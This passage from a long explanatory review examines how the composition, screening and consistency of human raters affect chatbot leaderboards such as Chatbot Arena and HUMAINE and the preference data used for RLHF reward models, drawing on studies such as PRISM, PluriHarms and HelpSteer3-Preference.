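5. Delete the selected votes, fit the scores again from scratch, and check whether the order has really changed.

The last step makes every reported reversal exact. The search can still miss reversals because some votes matter only in combination, an effect known as masking. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

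On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003 per cent, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python classes for installation, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer both times. The two visitors may have misclicked, or they may have wanted something GPT-5.1 didn't consider.

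The leader was easy to change mostly because the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied. After removing the second-placed model from the data, Huang and colleagues had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. After removing the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to delete 63, which is still only about 0.1 per cent of the votes. Arena also publishes rankings that account for sampling error by giving models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Deleting 29 votes changed the top group in that ranking.

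MT-bench's top ranking was much harder to reverse. The benchmark consists of 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 per cent, was enough to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions made the difference. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because a version of MT-bench with an AI judge also needed 1.7 per cent of its votes deleted, far more than any of the crowdsourced leaderboards. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

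Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes and to flipping them so that the other model wins. Flipping a vote is the closest of these to a change of raters, since it has the same effect as replacing a rater with someone who has the opposite preference. The table compares their results with those of Huang and colleagues.

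| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change the leader (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions that change the leader (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips that change the leader (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

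Flipping a vote usually has about the same effect as deleting two, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. The two teams' deletion counts differ, in one case by a factor of ten. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set of votes that reverses the result, so each count is only an upper bound on the minimum.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For two models near the middle of the Chatbot Arena table, one flip was enough to swap them, and 12 were enough to meet the stricter test. The ranking as a whole was more stable. Thirty flips, chosen to disrupt the order as much as possible, lowered its Kendall correlation with the original to about 0.985, where 1 means an identical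 order. That means only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order.

### Worst cases and realistic shifts

Both teams chose votes by their effect on the result, which no recruiter does. In the threshold formula, picking individual votes is equivalent to having one group that always prefers A and another that never does, a gap of 100 points. If A wins 54% of 1,000 judgements, flipping 40 votes for A produces a tie. If the available groups differ by only 10 points, the developer has to replace 400 judgements to get the same result.

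Deleting votes at random gives very different results. Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other datasets. But random deletion leaves the mix of raters roughly unchanged, so it understates what a change in that mix could do. A real shift, such as a site becoming popular in a new country, adds or removes votes that tend to favour the same models, though not all of them do. Its effect should usually lie between those of the two experiments. Measuring it more precisely requires votes labelled by the kind of person who cast them, as in HUMAINE, which compares demographic groups.

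More votes will not necessarily reduce the worst-case sensitivity. According to the abstract of an ICML keynote on the work by Huang and colleagues, it depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and does not disappear as data accumulate. For a single pair, this follows from the threshold formula, because the share of votes that must change depends on the size of the lead, not on the number of votes.

Neither team trained a language model on the altered votes, so their counts don't show how many judgements it would take to change a chatbot's answers. Reward models often use the same Bradley–Terry formula as leaderboards, but a leaderboard has thousands of votes on a few dozen models, whereas a training set may have one comparison for each of many thousands of prompts. With a single comparison per prompt, one rater may determine which of two responses the reward model learns to prefer. On the other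 hand, a small change in scores can swap two nearly tied models on a leaderboard, but in training a change that small has little effect on behaviour unless the penalty coefficient is low enough to magnify it.

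## How raters are recruited and screened

Each group's share of the judgements depends on where developers recruit, whom they accept, how much work they give each person and which answers they throw away. Developers rarely choose these shares directly, and modest differences at each step can add up. Suppose that 1,000 members of the two groups from the earlier example, which prefer response A 90 and 30 per cent of the time, apply for the work. Half of the applicants from group 1 pass the entry test, compared with 60 per cent from group 2. Accepted raters then label 50 pairs each in group 1 and 60 each in group 2.

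| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1's share | A's pooled win rate at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 40% | 54% |
| Accepted raters | 200 | 360 | 36% | 51% |
| Judgements | 10,000 | 21,600 | 32% | 49% |

B wins, although nobody set out to favour group 2.

### Vendors, platforms and countries

Developers often buy judgements from a vendor that recruits and manages the workers. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in *Lecture 8* of his online course. The work arrives in batches, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out the requirements.

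OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that men and women were about equally represented, 75 per cent of the team were under 35, and 90 per cent had an undergraduate or master's education. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports that the largest ethnic groups were Southeast Asian (52.6 per cent) and white (31.6 per cent). These figures come from a voluntary survey of a small team, so each respondent accounts for at least 2.5 percentage points.

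There is less information about Anthropic's early raters. Drawing on earlier papers, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic selected crowd workers for their writing skills and that most of the workers were white.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general questions, STEM and code, and Translated supplied those for languages other than English. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language they rated.

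| Task | Countries or regions with the most raters |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57%, United Kingdom 17%, Canada 11% |
| STEM | United States 59%, United Kingdom 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | United States 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

A model trained on these data learns what a good general answer looks like mostly from Americans, Britons and Canadians, and what good code looks like from a much more international group.

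The vendor may also affect how strongly raters express their preferences. Scale AI's raters usually called one response "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Scale AI adjusts pay for skill and local living costs, while Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. Pay helps determine who finds the work worth doing, so people's incomes can affect whether they take part.

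### Experts and product users

Developers increasingly want raters with specialist knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, either directly or through vendors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard of AI companies, mentions that Turing and Mercor have started supplying human-made data.

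Specialists can judge answers that a general crowd can't, but hiring them may change the mix of opinions on questions outside their expertise. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, recruited 100 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and asked each to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. More educated raters tended to give lower scores. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a panel of graduates will accept some prompts that a broader panel would call harmful.

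Users don't have to pass a test to give feedback on a product, such as by choosing between two ChatGPT replies or clicking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons found in many products. The mix of raters therefore depends on who uses the product and who responds, and daily users have more chances to respond than occasional ones. It is often unclear how much of this feedback is used in training. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screenshot of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between replies, but they only presume that OpenAI will use the answer to train a reward model.

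### Selecting for agreement with the developer

Early researchers often found that their raters disagreed with them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which raters chose the best of four options. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with their raters only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Random guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement. A later team gave its raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77 per cent agreement with them. The researchers on that team agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room for the raters to match them more closely.

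Developers also select raters who agree with them before the work begins. OpenAI's entry test for InstructGPT compared applicants' answers with its own on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. OpenAI later hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. These unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened team. These figures don't measure how often either group agreed with OpenAI.

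Checks can continue throughout the project. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers reviewed at least 10 per cent of every batch from their vendor and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels they reviewed. They did not require complete agreement, partly because that could add their own biases to the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) mentions another project that assembled "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, then gradually enlarged the group.

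An agreement test can greatly change the mix of raters. Suppose applicants must match the developer on at least eight of ten contested pairs. Members of one group share the developer's view on 90 per cent of such pairs, and members of another on 60 per cent. The first group passes 93 per cent of the time and the second 17 per cent, so if equal numbers apply, the first group makes up 85 per cent of those accepted. This selection is intended under Coyne's extension role, where raters apply the developer's own standards. But it makes the sample much less representative, which is a problem if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

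### Discarding answers that disagree

Screening can also happen after raters have answered. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three answers that agreed most. If even those three were more than two points apart, the researchers dropped the pair, because the task was probably too subjective or some raters had missed something important.

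Suppose 70 per cent of raters would answer −2 on some type of question and 30 per cent would answer 2. With five raters per pair, at least three always agree, and the filter keeps three identical answers, so every pair looks unanimous. The minority's answer is the one kept for 16 per cent of pairs. With three raters, the filter drops the 63 per cent of pairs on which they split, and the minority's answer is the one kept for only 7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

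HelpSteer3-Preference reports an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute the high score partly to this filtering, so the score doesn't show how much the original raters agreed.

### Unequal numbers of judgements

Forty contractors labelled the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, an average of 825 each. An average can hide large differences. Suppose ten of the forty had labelled 2,000 prompts each, and the other thirty had shared the remaining 13,000. A standard way to measure this concentration is the effective number of raters:

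(total judgements)² / (sum of each rater's judgements squared)

The work is about as concentrated as if 24 people had shared it equally. If the ten busiest raters, a quarter of the team, have similar tastes, 61 per cent of the labels reflect those tastes.

Li and colleagues avoided this by having every participant rate all 150 prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference spreads the work much more widely than InstructGPT did, since it kept three answers per pair, an average of about 19 per rater. But the country figures in the table above count raters, not judgements, so the 57 per cent of general raters who live in the United States may have supplied more or less than 57 per cent of the general answers. Employment rules can also affect how widely the work is spread. Translated limits new sign-ups so that its workers spend less unpaid time looking for jobs, which should also leave fewer people each doing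 more of the work.

### What developers do not disclose

*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them. Lambert, who recovered a copy, says labs don't normally release such instructions. Vendor contracts also often restrict developers from releasing the data.

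Companies seem to be disclosing less in general. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Training data was among the least transparent areas. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so a high level of disclosure is possible.

The index's questions to companies cover their five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions they gave, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections. A company could answer all of them and still leave out how many judgements each kind of rater supplied, how many people it rejected, and whether the rejected people tended to prefer different responses. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how close a result is to reversing.

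### Answers with no stable preference behind them

A rater who disagrees with the others may have made a mistake or may hold a different view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rater may also have no view. It draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

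Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it.
- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, so it may depend on wording or on what she happens to notice.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though she may still be settling her view.

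They argue that developers should find out which of these they have before deciding how to combine the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their first evidence from PRISM. In 44 cases, a rater scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

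They also searched PluriHarms, the dataset by Li and colleagues, for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, 71 per cent of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17 per cent differed by more than 30. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version.

### How many harm labels changed

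To test whether inconsistency affects pooled results, Ghafouri and colleagues carried out a simulation on PluriHarms:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy.
2. For each rater and theme, the researchers measured how much her ratings varied within the theme, then divided this by the variation in random selections of her own ratings. A high ratio counted as inconsistency.
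3. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.
4. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They did this with all raters, then with each half separately.

According to the abstract and main text, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But in the appendix, using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 labels, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, these are 11.3 and 7.3 per cent. The 18.6 per cent figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changes only 11.3 per cent of labels.

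Filtering out one half moves the average rating for the whole group by 6.6 points, about half the difference between the two halves. The 13-point shift reported in the paper is the full difference.

The more consistent raters gave higher harm scores, so filtering out inconsistent raters also removes the more permissive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data rather than just adding random noise. But their ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who considers every question about self-harm dangerous will have a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a question about the academic literature from a request for instructions will have a higher ratio, even if she would give the same answers next week. The filter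 may therefore remove careful raters along with confused ones.

A developer might not notice that the raters left after filtering were stricter. The demographic mix could look much the same, since age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Telling error from dissent

Screening is most useful against errors that follow a pattern. If some raters click at random, the leading model's pooled win rate moves towards 50 per cent, but on average it stays ahead. Raters who always pick the first response, or the longer one, can reverse the result.

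Some disagreement reflects who the raters are, which is the main argument against screening. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, as did frequent users of social media. Rater traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, or 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits, but random mistakes would not vary with raters' traits. A filter that removes unusual answers will therefore exclude some kinds of raters more often than others.

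Asking raters the same question twice helps to separate random mistakes from disagreement with the developer. Two raters might each match the developer's labels on 70 per cent of pairs, and so get the same score on an agreement test, for different reasons. The first shares the developer's views but makes random mistakes 30 per cent of the time. The second makes no mistakes but disagrees on principle with 30 per cent of the labels. When pairs are repeated, the first rater matches her own earlier answer only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the second always does.

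Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 per person, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers can also include reworded questions and a few with obvious answers. Raters who contradict themselves or miss the obvious answers are probably making errors. If a rater passes both checks, any disagreement with others on contested questions is probably sincere.

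These checks can't catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the task. If a rater takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer wants informative responses, her ratings will be consistent and she will seem to simply disagree with the other raters. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria.

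## What experiments show when the rater group changes

### Rankings by age, politics and ethnicity

HUMAINE is a chatbot leaderboard that records who cast each vote. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work for Prolific, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through the company. Each participant discussed a topic they chose with two anonymous models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups of raters: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom.

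Every participant belongs to several of these groups. To separate their effects, the researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each chatbot an overall score plus adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. To predict the choices of a 30-year-old Asian Democrat, the model adds the three matching adjustments to each chatbot's overall score. The model can separate the effect of being young from the effect of being a Democrat, but it has no term for an age gap that exists only among Democrats.

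| Raters grouped by | Average difference between a chatbot's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Some chatbots' ranks changed much more than the average. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the analysis gave it a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 for the two countries' combined population. Young Americans still preferred Magistral Medium.

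A very small difference in quality can produce a difference of two or three places. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. Sampling error can also change the rankings. The smallest group supplied 1,848 comparisons. If these were spread evenly, each chatbot would appear in 132 of them, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The analysis reduces this error by pulling each group's scores towards the overall scores. Sampling error doesn't explain why age had the largest effect, though, because the groups were of similar size.

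HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, so young and old raters may have disagreed partly because they asked about different things. In PRISM, the earlier dataset of feedback on 21 models, older people talked more about elections and travel, and the topic affected the ranking. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that Zephyr 7B did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A public leaderboard reflects differences in both topic and taste, but a developer who gives every rater the same prompts would see only the differences in taste, which may be smaller than HUMAINE's figures suggest.

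PRISM covered more of the world, with participants who were born in 75 countries. Among its largest regional differences, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, because the top ten models were close and chance alone can reorder close models. If model A wins 52 per cent of all judgements in a population, model B will still be ahead in 31 per cent of random samples of 100 judgements from that same population.

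### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes an experiment on who is worse off when everyone gets the model one group prefers, which rankings alone don't show. The researchers repeatedly drew panels from a US sample and a UK sample, and each panel chose the model its members had rated highest on average. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers then checked how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people the narrower panels excluded.

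Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated lower. In the US sample, panels of men served the population less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels of white people seemed to serve the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, while leaving non-white participants worse off.

That last result looks odd, since a representative panel should give a better picture of what the population wants. An example with invented ratings shows how it can happen.

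| | Average rating of model A | Average rating of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group (75% of people) | 70 | 66 |
| Minority group (25% of people) | 50 | 60 |
| Everyone | 65 | 64.5 |

On average, the population prefers A by half a point and the majority prefers it by 4 points. Assume that individuals vary around their group's average gap between A and B with a standard deviation of 30 points. A panel of 100 people from the majority then picks A about 91 per cent of the time. A representative panel of 100 picks A only about 56 per cent of the time, because half a point is small compared with the sampling noise. Using the majority panel instead of the representative one therefore raises the population's average rating by less than 0.2 points, but lowers the minority's average by 3.4 points.

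Whichever panel chooses the model, some people would have preferred a different one. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four she saw, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. More than half the time, the participant preferred one of the other three.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Training a new model tests more directly how raters affect behaviour. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored model had written these under different instructions, such as to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who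 believes in patriarchy, so the responses varied widely.

The researchers then used DPO to train one model on women's ratings and another on men's, with an equal number of ratings from each group. They did the same for liberals and conservatives, and for white and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven base models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies. Other experiments kept the raters the same and varied the method. The table lists both kinds of effect in percentage points.

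| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 3.5 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 |
| Five-point scale or binary scale | Toxicity | 4.4 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | Toxicity | 13.9 |
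| Keeping every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 20.3 |

Ali and colleagues found that models trained on ratings from women were less toxic, and those trained on ratings from liberals or white participants scored higher for emotional awareness. Their introduction gives these group effects as 3.4 to 5.0 points. They conclude that technical choices have stronger effects than demographics. Their table supports this for the training algorithm and the treatment of disagreement, but not for the rating scale. The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than the binary scale did, but the difference was 4.4 points, about the same as the group effects.

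Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings left very little to train on, which partly explains the unanimity result. Majority voting and averaging both reduce the data to one label per response, but averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points and majority voting by 15.8. Keeping every rating reduced it by 24.2. Majority voting therefore seems to lose information that averaging preserves, probably that a minority found a response much worse or better than the rest did.

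These group effects come from replacing every rater in one group with a rater from the other. If the effect is roughly proportional to the share of ratings that changes groups, moving ten percentage points of the ratings from liberals to conservatives would lower the emotional awareness score by about half a point.

The scores also don't show that one group's ratings produced a better model. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply by a single standard of emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants. They might also have given higher marks to the models trained on their own ratings, but they didn't rate those models in the experiment.

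It is also unclear how well the results would hold with new raters. All seven base models learned from the same people, so the consistency between models doesn't show that another sample of conservatives would produce the same effect. The comparison by ethnicity depends on 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Members of the same group also often disagreed. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Training models on two random halves of a single group would show how much of a 4-point difference can arise just from using different individuals.

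### Whose opinions reward models match

Other researchers start with finished reward models and look for the groups whose opinions the scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. Each question served as a prompt and each possible answer as a response. Elle converted each model's scores for the answers into percentages, then compared these with the percentages of each demographic group who chose each answer. A match of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible. A second test used PRISM.

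The level of the match depended mostly on the reward model. In PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. But the reward models largely matched the same groups better. In the survey data, the average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The best-matched people tended to live in the American South and to have less formal education, while people with more extreme political views tended to match poorly.

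Part of this pattern may come from how the method converts scores into percentages. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two answers. A reward model that scores the more popular answer 1 point higher gives it 73 per cent, for a match of 0.87. A reward model that scores it 3 points higher gives it 95 per cent, and the match drops to 0.65, although both models rank the same answer first. Similarly, reward models with small gaps between scores will match divided groups better than groups with strong shared views. That could produce a consistent order of groups regardless of what the raters thought.

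The audit can't show that raters caused the pattern either, because reward models start out as language models, which already reflect opinions in their training text. To find the raters' effect, a researcher would have to train the same reward model on different groups' judgements and compare the results. In another audit, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found significant differences between groups when they tested reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity.

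Audits of language models that label text in place of human raters have produced conflicting results. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that on three of its four datasets the models' labels were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the pattern depended on the model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The probability that a model agreed with a member of any group was between 0.46 and 0.55.

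### How little background reveals about one rater

If demographic groups had very different tastes, knowing a rater's background should make their answers easier to predict. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, such as judging how offensive a comment is or whether a conversation with an AI is safe. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

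For people whose other ratings were in the training data, background information improved the predictions slightly and the identification number improved them much more. For new people, background information made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues found that background had helped mainly with raters whose unusual combination of traits identified them as individuals. The model had therefore learned what particular people thought, and hardly anything about how opinions varied with age group or gender.

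In PluriHarms, rater traits explained only a small part of the variation in harm scores. Factors other than demographics can also explain little. In PRISM, features of the responses, including their length, formatting and refusals, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

A weak predictor of individual answers can still decide a close contest. Suppose two equally large groups judge responses A and B. The first prefers A 55 per cent of the time and the second prefers it 45 per cent of the time. Knowing a rater's group lets us guess her choice correctly 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. For two equal groups and a pooled win rate of one half, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

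(p₁ − p₂)²

which in this case is 0.1², or 1 per cent. Yet A wins in one group and B wins in the other. If the developer collects 10,000 judgements, the differences between individuals mostly cancel out, while the 10-point gap between the groups remains. By the threshold formula, if A leads with 51 per cent, moving ten percentage points of the judgements from the first group to the second is enough to produce a tie.

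Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Their statistical method normally measures odds, so this probably means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower. On that reading, if half the women called a response toxic, about 45 per cent of the men would. With a gap of that size, gender explains only a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Even replacing every woman with a man could reverse the verdict only on responses where opinion was already almost evenly divided.

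The test by Orlikowski and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out group differences large enough to matter when ratings are pooled. A 5-point gap would be hard to detect by predicting individual ratings, particularly on the AI safety task, where all 36,050 ratings came from 104 people. The test does show that a rater's demographic profile isn't a good guide to her opinions, so two panels with the same mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups can still have different preferences.

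### Responses that hide disagreement

Experiments can also understate the differences between groups when the responses that raters compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a developer's model produces only secular replies, comparing them will not reveal this disagreement.

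Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared responses to 60 everyday prompts. Some contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. In every country the average participant fell near the middle of both scales, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. Replacing Italian raters with French ones might therefore change the average less than replacing traditional Italians with secular Italians.

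The 21 language models in the study were much more alike. Their English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets, on average, included a traditional response. Standard training methods failed to learn preferences for traditional or security-minded responses from data like these or from the PRISM data, even though the PRISM responses came from 21 different models. Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 per cent.

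The choice of responses can make the same two groups look very different or exactly alike. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another prefer a religious reply to a secular one, moving ten percentage points of the judgements from the first group to the second lowers the religious reply's win rate by 6 points. If both groups split evenly between two secular replies, the same shift has no effect on that comparison. Group differences measured on ordinary model outputs may therefore understate how much people disagree. Ali and colleagues deliberately varied their responses, which may have brought out larger differences than a company's usual training data would.

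### Group differences and changes of mind

All these comparisons treat each group's preferences as fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's answers change when they face the same choice again. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

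On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when the considerations were balanced. Some changes looked random, but others seemed to follow a pattern, as when people came to rely more on the one or two factors they considered most important. A model trained to predict each person's choices usually became less accurate over time for participants whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted a lot.

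Random changes of this kind tend to hide group differences. Suppose a share p of a group prefers A, and each member gives the opposite of her settled answer with probability e. The observed win rate for A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If raters in both groups record the opposite of their real preference at the same rate, e, the measured gap between the groups is the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A real gap of 10 points appears as 8.8 points when e is 6 per cent and as 6 points when e is 20 per cent.

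Two rater groups with the same preferences can produce different win rates if one group answers less consistently. Suppose 80 per cent of each group prefers response A, but one group departs from its settled answers 6 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A's observed win rates are then 76 and 68 per cent, and the 8-point gap could be mistaken for a difference in taste. But this inconsistency can't make A win in one group and lose in the other, since both rates stay above 50 per cent. A reversal on the same pair of responses is therefore better evidence of different preferences than a difference in the size of the lead.

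Shifts in opinion that move both groups in the same direction are a bigger problem when the groups answer at different times. In the example below, both groups like A less in June than in March.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Younger raters who prefer A | 55% | 52% |
| Older raters who prefer A | 45% | 42% |

The gap between the groups is 10 points in both months. A developer who asked the younger raters in March and the older ones in June would measure a gap of 13 points, and the reverse order would give 7. Even if the two groups had the same preferences, the developer would still measure a 3-point gap and might wrongly attribute it to the change of raters.

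We can therefore attribute a difference between data from two periods to rater composition only if it is larger than the net change we would see by asking the same people again. If 12 of 100 people switch from A to B and another 12 switch from B to A, 24 people have changed their answers but the pooled win rate is the same. The 6 to 20 per cent that Keswani and colleagues found counts every departure from a person's usual answer, so it does not measure how much a pooled result would move.

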